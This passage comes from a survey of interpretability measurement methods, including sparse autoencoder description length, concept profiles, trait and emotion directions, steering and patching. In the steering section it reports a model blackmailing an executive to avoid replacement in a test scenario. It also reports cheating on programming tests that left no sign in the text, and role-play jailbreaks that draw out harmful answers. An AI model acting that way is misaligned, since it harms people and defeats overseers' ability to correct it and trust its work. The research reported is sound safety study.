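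For a real autoencoder on GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would ever be active, the minimum possible, but naming it would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total for this case at 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength. Their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits, so the autoencoder still has the lower total, but by much less. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance, while the alternatives lose nothing.

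Description length can also be used to decide when to split features into more dictionary entries. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on a tenth of tokens. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-entry version always has fewer active entries on average, but if each entry is coded separately, whether it takes fewer bits depends on how often the features coincide. If they are independent, two entries take 0.94 bits per token and three take 0.95, so splitting slightly lengthens the description. If they occur together on 8 per cent of tokens, three entries take 0.69 bits per token, while two still take 0.94.

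Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that rebuilt the images equally well. Autoencoders with very few active entries had entries close to whole memorised digits, while those with many had entries for small fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its entries looked like pen strokes. This is encouraging, but people already know that digits consist of strokes, and nobody has a comparable answer to check against for a language model.

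Several choices remain open, including how precisely to record the strengths. Suppose that the larger of the two invented dictionaries had 45 active entries instead of 30. At 8 bits per strength, the smaller dictionary would need fewer bits in total (886 against 894), but at 12 bits per strength the larger would need fewer (1,074 against 1,086). Fixing the permitted error narrows the choice of precision, since coarser strengths rebuild the activations less accurately, but someone still has to decide how much error to permit.

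Another choice is whether to count the bits needed to store the dictionary. If each direction is a list of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the larger dictionary's extra 49,152 entries take about 302 million bits. In the original example, with 30 active entries, the larger dictionary saves about 274 bits per token, so it makes up for those extra bits after about 1.1 million tokens. Autoencoders train on far more text than that, so Ayonrinde and colleagues can leave the dictionary out of the count. Over a single conversation, the smaller dictionary would take fewer bits in total.

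A short message can also be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) develop this into a general framework in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They treat a model as a wiring diagram of parts and attach an explanation to each part. When the explanations are combined according to the diagram, they must agree with a description of what the whole model does. Each explanation must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct its part to within a stated error, which rules out explanations such as "a mathematical function".

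Within those limits, Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation. They allow the diagram to change as long as the model's function stays the same. For example, a classifier that names an animal and its colour may use the same parts for both tasks, while an equivalent diagram may have a separate part for each. Faithfulness is comparatively easy to define here, because the researcher can check an explanation against the whole model. Complexity is harder to define, because the length of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows and wants to find out. Gauderis and colleagues therefore measure the diagram's length instead, and they prove that under certain conditions a shorter diagram guarantees a shorter explanation.

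## Stating how strongly a concept is present

A count records only whether each feature is active, but many questions about a model are about degree. A developer may want to know whether a chatbot has become more flattering since its last update, or how strongly a neuron responds to loops in computer code. Raw activations aren't enough to answer these questions, because anyone can rescale a neuron and because the same concept produces different activations in different texts.

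Two methods are meant to measure how strongly a concept is present on a scale. The calibrated concept profile compares a neuron's response to a concept with how much that neuron varies on ordinary text. Trait directions measure how far the whole residual stream has moved towards the state it is typically in when the model displays an emotion or a trait such as flattery.

### How to build a concept profile

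*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) developed the profile for Python code. Its concepts, called constructs, are either pieces of grammar, such as the `for` loop, or built-in names, such as `len`. Wilam starts from the premise that a reading depends on which texts the researcher uses. In a few handwritten examples, every loop may appear at the top of a short program, so a neuron that seems to respond to loops may be responding to short programs. Passages of real code vary more, but nobody can say exactly what population of texts they represent. The method has six steps.

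1. Declare the prompts. A program generates short pieces of code from a written list of everything that can vary around the construct, including variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs. It draws each of these at its rate in a collection of 253,398 public Python files. Set A contains the construct in its role. Set B contains the same word out of that role, such as `for` in a comment or as part of a name. Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.
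2. Take a difference. For each neuron, average the activation at the construct's first token over set A and subtract the average at the same word over set B. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to single prompts, and the subtraction removes the response to the word itself.
3. Convert the unit. Divide by the neuron's ordinary spread, which is how much its activation varies over set C. The result is the neuron's entry in the profile. Neurons vary more in some places than in others, so Wilam measures the spread separately for four classes of token in each fifth of the prompt.
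4. Draw again. Generate a second batch of prompts with the same basic forms of the construct but new surroundings, and compute a second profile. The disagreement between the two profiles is the noise unit.
5. Check the instrument. Two of the nine checks are a gate. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set, so neither should give a sizeable profile. If the real profile is no larger than the 95th percentile of these empty ones, nobody should read it. The other seven checks limit what a researcher may conclude.
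6. Read the profile. Wilam records its overall size, how concentrated it is, and the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest entries, which he calls the construct's carriers. He then compares these across stages of training.

For example, if a neuron's activation averages 0.9 on set A and 0.3 on set B, with an ordinary spread of 0.2, its entry is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3. This means the construct's role raises the neuron's activation by three times its ordinary spread. If a second neuron averages 14 on set A and 11 on set B, with a spread of 6, its entry is 0.5. The second neuron's raw difference is five times as large (3 versus 0.6), but it is only half of that neuron's ordinary spread.

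Suppose that on the second draw the first neuron averages 0.88 and 0.32. Its entry is then 2.8, and the change of 0.2 comes from the prompts alone. An entry of 2.9 later in training would therefore be no evidence that the neuron has changed. A fall to 1.5 would be more than seven times as large as the change caused by the prompts.

Dividing by the spread removes a neuron's arbitrary scale, because rescaling it multiplies the difference and the spread by the same factor. The sign can still be arbitrary in neurons with an extra multiplying branch, where reversing the sign of that branch and of the outgoing weights turns an entry of 3 into −3 without changing the model's function. A list of the neurons with the largest entries stays the same after this reversal only if it ranks them by absolute value.

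Wilam compares whole profiles by converting their cosine similarity to a distance, d = √(2(1 − cos)). If the two draws have a cosine of 0.986, the noise unit is √0.028, or about 0.17. Two profiles with a cosine of 0.90 are 0.45 apart, or 2.7 noise units. The unit depends on the number of prompts. Four times as many would roughly halve the random disagreement between draws, so the same difference between profiles would be about twice as many units. It is a good noise floor, but other researchers could not adopt it as a standard unit like the degree or the metre.

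A large entry also does not show that a neuron represents exactly the named concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests scores for how well a description fits a neuron. One of its checks deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower the score of a correct description. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the 1 per cent of inputs that contain a concept and zero on the rest. The difference between its mean activations on labelled and unlabelled inputs is 10. Deleting half the labels lowers this difference only to 9.95, because the inputs that lose their labels join a much larger group and barely change its average. The paper lists the difference of mean activations among the scores that fail at least one of its checks.

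Wilam's shuffling corrupts the labels far more thoroughly, so passing that test does not rule out this problem. A neuron that responds to every kind of loop can have as large an entry for `for` as one that responds only to `for` loops. In the model he studied, the neurons that carried `for` were concentrated among those that also carried many other constructs.

### What the profiles showed in a code model

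Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open model for writing code, which has 147,456 neurons. He built prompts for 188 constructs, with 720 prompts per set in each draw. To be included, a construct's word had to begin with the same token in at least 80 per cent of the prompts. Nineteen constructs failed this requirement, which is separate from the nine checks. Most of them involve symbols such as arithmetic operators, which the tokenizer often merges with their neighbours. The main results cover the remaining 169.

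The two gating checks need a separate record for every prompt. Wilam kept these records for 31 constructs, and all 31 passed both checks. Their profiles were at least 7.2 times the threshold from shuffled labels and at least 6.0 times the threshold from split sets. The other checks gave more mixed results.

| What Wilam varied or examined | Result |
|---|---|
| New surroundings, same proportions | Median cosine of 0.986 between the two profiles |
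| Fewer prompts | 56 of the 720 usually enough for a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile |
| Longer prompts | Median of 2.4% of a construct's neurons affected, but 49% for `for` and 55% for `with` |
| Different proportions of surroundings | Median shift of 2.34 noise units |
| Neighbouring constructs in sets A and B | Not matched for eight statements; correcting this moves `for` by 2.95 noise units and `with` by 5.50 |
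| Stated margins of error | Too narrow for 33 of the 188 constructs |
| Minimum value allowed for the ordinary spread | Shift of at most 0.035 noise units |

Changing the proportions of the surroundings moved the typical profile more than twice as far as redrawing them did. A profile therefore depends on the population of code as well as the model, and teams that choose different populations should expect different profiles. The carriers also depend on which positions the spread is measured over. When Wilam measured it over broader classes of position, the new carriers overlapped with the original ones by a median of 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the classes. For many constructs, the difference was larger than redrawing the prompts would explain.

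Wilam also took readings from two untrained copies of the network. The profiles from their two draws still agreed, with a cosine of about 0.71, so a repeatable profile alone does not show that a network has learned anything. But the untrained profiles were much smaller, with a size of about 6, compared with 49 to 69 at every stage of training. Their carriers also overlapped by only 0.28 from one draw to the next, compared with 0.84 in the trained network.

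A common alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept from the activations. Probes distinguished sets A and B with a median accuracy of 99.8 per cent at the earliest trained stage and 99.9 per cent at the end, so their accuracy could hardly show any change in between. The profile could also be used to make finer distinctions, such as between Python's use of `for` in loops and in comprehensions, which are a compact way of building lists. The carriers for these two roles overlapped by about 0.26, compared with 0.05 expected by chance and about 0.87 for two draws of the same role.

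To test whether the carriers affect the output, Wilam set their activations to zero and measured the loss at places where the grammar dictates the next token, such as the colon that ends the first line of a loop. Only 16 constructs have such places in the prompts. At the end of training, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing an equally large random set of neurons, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.70. The effect was positive for 14 of the 16 constructs, and for 8 it was larger than the effect of any of 320 random sets.

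Carriers chosen with a single spread for all positions had an even larger effect, 0.73 nats. Wilam's explanation is that the finer measurement leaves out neurons whose activations are large only because of their position in the text, and that removing large activations does more damage regardless of what they represent. If so, the removal test supports the general approach but can't determine which list of carriers is correct.

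Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tested how long such a list stays valid by taking readings from the same model at 35 stages of training, between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The model's loss on tokens dictated by the grammar had mostly levelled off by 84 billion tokens, but the carriers of all 169 constructs were still changing at the end, by more than the noise. To check that he would have noticed if they had settled, he added artificial settling to the data. The method detected an abrupt halt in over 99 per cent of cases, but it could miss a gradual one that began after about 500 billion tokens.

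By the end of training, only 14 per cent of the carriers from the 84-billion stage were still carriers. Removing that older set did a median of 0.14 nats more damage than removing random neurons, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Neurons that stopped being carriers of a construct became carriers again 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for similar neurons that had not just stopped. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons and that the model uses a changing sample of them. A list of carriers made at one stage of training therefore describes only that stage.

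The unit also changes during training. The raw size of the response fell for 148 of the 169 constructs, but the converted size, measured in units of ordinary spread, rose for 144 because the ordinary spread shrank. For the `for` loop, the raw size fell from 184.5 to 96.0 while the converted size rose from 239.6 to 251.5. Wilam therefore uses the converted entries to identify carriers but reports response sizes in raw units, which depend on the arbitrary scale.

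Wilam says he has not measured whether generated prompts give the same profiles as real code, or how far public Python differs from the model's training data, which covered 607 programming languages. The two draws share eight basic forms of each construct, so the disagreement between them doesn't reflect the effect of choosing other forms. The readings come from neurons at one token in short prompts, and he has not tried longer texts, attention heads, the residual stream or a second model. The method also needs a list of concepts, so unlike a sparse autoencoder, it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of.

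### From contrasting prompts to a direction

No grammatical rule identifies where a character trait occurs in text, so researchers get examples by asking a model to act the trait out. Chen and colleagues introduced the usual method, called persona vectors, in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues use it with small changes in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). For a trait such as "evil", they write prompts that elicit it and contrasting prompts that suppress it, and the model responds to both. A second model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard responses that score too low on either. They average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each group's remaining responses, then subtract one average from the other to get the trait direction, v.

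A reading is the projection of an activation h on this direction:

reading = h · v / ‖v‖.

Suppose a stream has two numbers, and its average is (4, 5) for evil responses and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5. An activation of (2, 1) has a reading of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. The harmless average has a reading of 1.4 and the evil average 6.4, so 2 is close to harmless. A positive reading alone does not mean that the model is somewhat evil, because zero is not the harmless level on this scale.

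Rotating the stream leaves the reading unchanged, but rescaling it does not. In a model that normalises the stream before every use, multiplying everything written into the stream by 10 would not change the output but would raise the reading from 2 to 20. Dividing by the length of h removes this dependence and gives a cosine, here 0.89. Another solution is to state readings as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer.

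A concept can also be contrasted with the average of many related concepts instead of with its opposite. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To find a direction for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral texts. They stress that these directions do not imply that the model feels anything.

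*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a chat model is keeping to its usual assistant character. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost. Subtracting a model's average activations over the role-playing answers from its average over ordinary answers gave a direction, and the measure is the position of the model's activations along it.

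### Comparing trait readings with behaviour

One test compares readings with the requested level of a trait. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote standing instructions for a chatbot at five levels of each trait. Readings rose linearly with the level, though only weakly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This shows that the readings follow the instructions, but not that they follow what the chatbot then writes.

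Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings at the last token before a reply with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens. The correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. But the test used only eight prompts, and both sets of readings used the same directions. It therefore shows that a reading taken before the reply largely persists into it, but it didn't check whether an independent judge would find the same emotion in the text.

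Their other tests are less circular. The reading for "terrified" was higher when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when an otherwise identical message said 1,000. They also had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned the choices into a ranking score like those used in chess. Readings for "blissful" correlated with this score at 0.71, and readings for "hostile" at −0.74.

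Lu and colleagues tested whether a reading predicts later behaviour. They began conversations with the model in different roles, measured the first reply's position on the Assistant Axis and then asked an unrelated harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the model gave a harmful answer. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Some of the remaining variation depends on which other character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

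Developers would also like to use trait readings to monitor fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but this requires a direction to keep its meaning while the weights change. There is some evidence that directions do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took directions from early in the training of the open model OLMo-3 7B and added them to the finished chat model, where they still produced the corresponding traits. Sofroniew and colleagues used one set of directions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Readings from the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Training had raised readings for subdued emotions such as "brooding" and lowered them for exuberant ones. This comparison assumes that the directions mean the same thing in both versions.

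*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of one model, each towards a different trait, and measured how each copy's average activation on 50 neutral prompts shifted. Every pair of these shifts had a positive cosine similarity, and a component common to all of them made up about half the length of each. A reading might therefore rise just because the model was fine-tuned. A fair comparison needs a second copy of the model that has had a similar amount of training on unrelated material.

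### Adding the direction to a running model

A direction might predict behaviour without influencing it. To find out, researchers add some of it to the stream while the model writes, a technique called steering:

h ← h + c μ v / ‖v‖,

where μ is the typical length of the stream at that layer and c is the strength. If μ is 50 and c is 0.05, each step moves the activation 2.5 units along the direction.

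Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They used an early version of the model because the final one so readily recognised the scenario as a test that it didn't blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the direction for "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding "calm" lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent.

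The same two directions affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. As the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5 to 70 per cent. In one example, steering towards "desperate" led the model to cheat without any sign of desperation in its text. If that is common, someone reading only the text would miss the change.

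Adding more of a direction sometimes reduced the behaviour. A little of the "angry" direction made blackmail more frequent, but a lot made it less frequent, because the model then exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), moving activations towards joy left the text fluent, while moving them towards anger produced garbled profanity, so equal steps in the two directions had unequal effects.

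*PERSONA* (2026) reports that scores for ten ordinary personality traits, given by judge models from three companies, rose steadily as more of each trait's direction was added. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that steering with emotion directions extracted by another method produced the intended emotion in 91 per cent of test cases.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two open models. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits became clearly stronger under steering. Another 24, including resourcefulness and trustworthiness, already scored at least 70 out of 100 and rose by no more than 10 points. The small gains are partly due to the scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce examples of "evil", so the standard method gave no direction for that trait, but a direction from a fine-tuned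 version of the model worked. Failure to find a direction may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the model.

Steering can also succeed with quite different directions. The earliest directions Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of the initial training, yet they still steered the finished model. So two directions that both produce a trait may give very different readings on the same text, and successful steering does not show which one to use for measurement.

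Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading on the Assistant Axis and, whenever an activation fell below it, added just enough of the axis's direction to bring it back to the minimum. With a minimum of 3 and a reading of 2, for instance, they would add one unit. The minimum was the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 earlier responses, which is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. On prompts that use role-play to extract harmful answers, the method reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the percentile and the layers by comparing results on similar tests, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

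### Zero, unit and noise

In a concept profile, an entry of zero means that a neuron responds equally to a word whether or not the word has the role in question. Traits have no equivalent comparison, because a reply that suppresses flattery differs from one that merely lacks it. Researchers have chosen different comparisons, which produce different scales. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compare a trait with its opposite, Sofroniew and colleagues compare an emotion with the average emotion, and Lu and colleagues compare the assistant with the average role.

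Subtracting the average of all the emotion directions can affect which traits look like opposites. It makes the directions add up to zero, so some must have negative cosine similarity with others. This may contribute to the negative cosine similarity between joy and sadness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the 24 fine-tuned models, traits that were opposites in behaviour pointed in opposite directions no more than random pairs did, even with the common component removed. This is a reason to doubt that a single line with a neutral point in the middle can represent both traits in a pair.

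The units differ too. Sofroniew and colleagues report readings as cosines, as standard deviations across 6,000 transcripts and as fractions of the 99th percentile within one transcript. Zeng and colleagues steer by multiples of the raw difference between averages, so a strength of 2.5 is a bigger push for a trait whose averages are further apart. Stating strength as a fraction of the stream's typical length avoids this problem and is the easiest to compare between models, but it measures the size of the push rather than the size of its effect.

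Transferring a direction between models is harder still, because each model has its own coordinates. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that earlier studies of emotion steering mainly worked within single models, and it tests transfer only after aligning the models' activations. Some structure seems to carry over, however. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction along which roles differ ranks them in nearly the same order in all three of their models, with correlations above 0.92. Researchers could use a few of these roles as fixed points in every model, as thermometer makers used freezing and boiling water. That would give the scales a common zero and a common length, but would not show that the steps in between are equal.

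A noise floor would be easier to add, because Wilam's second draw is not specific to code or to neurons. A researcher could write two independent sets of contrasting prompts, extract a direction from each and report how far the readings differ on the same conversation. Linking concept profiles to behaviour would take more work. The existing evidence covers 16 constructs in one small model and comes from removing thousands of neurons at once.

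## Measuring how much each part contributes

Wilam tested his list of carriers by removing them and recording how much the loss rose. Another proposal uses this kind of change as the measurement itself, defining a component's effect as how far the model's output moves when an experimenter changes the component and lets the later parts of the model respond.

An effect has the same unit as the output. Researchers often use the difference between the logits of two tokens, such as a right and a wrong answer. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no natural zero. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so it is zero when the tokens are equally likely. A difference of 3 means one token is about 20 times as likely as the other. Rescaling a neuron or rotating the residual stream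 doesn't alter an effect, provided the experimenter converts the intervention to the new coordinates.

### Patching one component at a time

The standard way to measure an effect is activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure in which the experimenter runs the model three times.

1. Run it on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
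2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The component's effect is 1 − (−2) = 3 logits, which is half of the 6-logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Researchers often report this fraction, which makes effects easier to compare across prompts.

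Measuring the change in probability instead of the logit difference can hide components that lower the right answer's score. Zhang and Nanda show this with a common test in which the model completes a sentence like "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Alice handed a book to", where the right answer is "Bob". GPT-2 Small has two such components, attention heads called Negative Name Movers. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads fell below the detection threshold when measured by probability, but both passed it when measured by logit difference.

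The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name, patching detected only one of the three main heads that raise the right name's score. Almost every version of the method found all three when they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the neuron layers on recalling facts was two to five times as high when they added random noise to the model's input as when they swapped words. They recommend swapping words, because noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. Researchers have to report which comparison they used, because the measured effect always depends on it.

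### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, and a single layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation starts to move. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every component. Multiplying it by the intended change gives the estimated effect:

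estimated effect = gradient × change in activation.

For example, suppose raising an activation by d changes the logit difference by 2d − 0.5d². The gradient at d = 0 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2d. For a change of 0.1, the estimate is 0.2 and the true effect is 0.195. For a change of 2, the estimate is 4 but the true effect is only 2, because the estimate ignores the curvature of the response.

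Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of this curvature and found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the full response was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the function inside the neuron, and almost uncorrelated with it. They also measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of effects. It ran from 7 to 69 per cent across fourteen combinations of model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

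Their correction adds a term for the curvature, which in the example above is −0.5d². It reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen combinations. In the fourteenth, the change in activation was so large that the correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18 per cent.

Another remedy is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched 256 neurons per layer, some chosen because they had the largest estimated effects and the rest as a representative sample. They then added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17 to 26 per cent less error than patching only the neurons with the largest estimates,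 using the same computing time.

They also corrected each head's average effect over many prompts, using errors measured on earlier prompts. This helps only if similar errors recur elsewhere. The correction reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent on the fact-completion task but raised it by 52 per cent in one model on the names task, probably because the measured cases had unusually large estimates and did not represent the rest.

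### Changing several components at once

Some outputs have no usable gradient, such as the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly. Testing every component separately is then slow, but an experimenter can change many at once and work out their separate effects afterwards. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of attention heads and recorded the accuracy each time. They fitted one effect per head, with a penalty that pushes most effects to zero. This method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects add up, so it treats any interaction between heads as noise.

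Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Testing them one by one takes 1,024 evaluations, and choosing five heads by repeating the search after each removal takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues' best version needed 100 to 200 evaluations. Switching off the five heads it chose for mathematics lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 41 percentage points and average accuracy on four general tests by about 1. The list of heads was less reliable, since with 100 evaluations it included on average only a third of the top five from the one-by-one search, and with 300 about half. Bair and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two heads causing most of the damage, which makes the others hard to rank.

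The effect of changing several parts together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring neuron layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

### Mechanistic tomography

These methods return different numbers, but Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes them all in one form:

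y = Ax + w.

Here x lists the unknown effects, one for each component. Each row of A lists how strongly one intervention changes each component. The matching entry of y is the measured change in the output, divided by the overall size of the intervention. The remaining term, w, is the part of y that the weighted sum of effects doesn't capture, including the model's nonlinear response, sampling error and errors due to a poor choice of components.

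Patching one component at a time gives rows with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, whereas Bair and colleagues' rows have many 1s. A gradient gives the effects of very small changes directly, so there are no equations to solve, but it gives no information about w for changes as large as a real intervention.

Suppose two components, P and Q, have effects of 1.2 and 0.6 logits when changed fully, and an experimenter who doesn't know this makes two mixed interventions. One changes P fully and Q by half, and moves the output by 1.5 logits. The other changes P by half and Q fully, and moves it by 1.2. The equations are

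x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.5 and 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 1.2.

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first leaves 1.5x₂ = 0.9, so x₂ = 0.6 and x₁ = 1.2. The experimenter has recovered both effects without changing either component alone. If each intervention had changed P and Q by the same amount, repeating the interventions would still have given only the sum of the effects.

Now suppose that the components also interact, so that changing both fully moves the output by an extra 0.6 logits, and partial changes add 0.6 times the product of the two strengths. Each mixed intervention then gives 0.3 logits more than before, so the readings are 1.8 and 1.5. The same calculation now gives effects of 1.4 and 0.8, which fit both readings exactly even though the true effects are still 1.2 and 0.6. The experimenter can detect the error by changing both components fully, because the fitted effects predict 2.2 logits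 and the true response is 2.4. With a third unknown for the product of the two strengths, the three readings are enough to recover the two true effects and the interaction of 0.6.

The example also shows why w depends on the interventions. If x stands for the true separate effects, w is 0.3 in each of the first two interventions and 0.6 in the third. It varies because each row of A determines how far the model moves from its normal state and which interactions come into play. An ordinary instrument might have the same random error whatever it measures, and averaging repeated readings would reduce that error, but averaging many repeats of one row still leaves the sum wrong by the same amount.

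### Interventions that are too large or too small

The overall size of an intervention, ε, affects the error in two opposing ways. A larger intervention moves the model further from the region where its response is nearly a straight line. This error grows with ε², and dividing the reading by ε leaves an error that grows with ε. A very small intervention keeps the response nearly straight, but any fixed error in the measured output, from rounding for example, grows when the experimenter divides by a small number. Erramilli proves an upper limit on the total error, which has the form

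cε + τ/ε + ν,

where c depends on the curvature and on how far the intervention moves the activations, τ is the fixed error, and ν is the sampling error left after the division. If c is 0.01 and τ is 0.04, the first two terms add up to 0.085 at a size of 0.5, fall to 0.04 at a size of 2, and return to 0.085 at a size of 8. The best size is √(τ/c), which is 2 here. Erramilli did not estimate these constants for his models, so the formula explains the trade-off but does not supply a setting. Running the original and changed versions on the same prompts helps, because errors that they share cancel before the division.

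### How many corrections the effects need

Erramilli recommends starting with the simplest set of effects and testing its predictions on held-out interventions, meaning ones not used to fit it. If the predictions fail, a small correction may be enough. For example, if the gradient overestimates every effect by the same proportion, multiplying all the estimates by a single number, called a gain, corrects them.

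The calibration dimension is the smallest number of corrections, taken from a series declared in advance, that brings the error on held-out interventions down to an acceptable level. A value of 0 means that the original effects already predict well enough. A value of 1 may mean a single gain for all components, and 2 may mean separate gains for two groups. Adding more gains cannot supply a missing interaction, so if the error remains too high, the experimenter has to add products of components or choose different components. The calibration dimension depends on the declared corrections, the acceptable error and the range of interventions, as well as on the network.

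Erramilli tested the single gain on a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose visible symbols depend on a changing hidden state. Each of the 32 components was a layer at a token position. The test covered nine combinations of data and interventions, each with 72 interventions for fitting and 32 held out for testing. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. At the larger of two intervention sizes, one fitted gain raised the mean held-out R² of the gradient estimates from .818 to .960, compared with .969 for fitting a sparse set of effects from scratch. A gain fitted to eight interventions reached .948, although some of the nine combinations still had a noticeable gap.

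In the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the components were directions at eight layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and each intervention pushed the activations along a mixture of them. The output was the log-probability of starting a refusal compared with that of starting to comply. On 128 held-out interventions and 224 held-out prompts, a sum of separate effects with a correction for size reached an R² of .983. Adding the products of all 28 pairs of directions raised this to .984 and did not detectably reduce the average error, though the margin of uncertainty allowed for a reduction of slightly more than 5 per cent. The test interventions were between the two sizes used for fitting, so their effects were easier to predict than those of larger interventions.

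### When one part's effect depends on another

Explaining the names task in GPT-2 Small does require accounting for interactions between groups of heads. Earlier research had identified three such groups. The three Name Movers raise the right name's score, the eight Backup Name Movers do so mainly when the Name Movers are missing, and the two Negative Name Movers lower it. Erramilli removed groups by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured in logits how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's.

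On one sentence pattern, removing the Name Movers reduced the lead by 0.46 and removing the backups reduced it by 0.35. Removing both groups reduced it by 1.87, much more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.81. The backups look unimportant as long as the Name Movers are working.

The Negative Name Movers interacted with the Name Movers even more strongly. Averaged over eight versions of the prompt, removing the negative heads raised the lead by 2.27, and removing the Name Movers lowered it by 0.30. Adding these effects gives an expected rise of 1.97, but removing both groups together raised the lead by only 0.14. The negative heads mostly counteract what the Name Movers add, so they have little to suppress when the Name Movers are missing.

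To find out which interactions help with prediction, Erramilli measured 240 combinations of heads on one sentence pattern and tested each model on combinations he had not used to fit it.

| Terms in the model | Held-out R² | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effect of each group | .752 | .386 |
| Plus Name Movers × backups | .774 | .377 |
| Plus Name Movers × negative heads | .887 | .259 |
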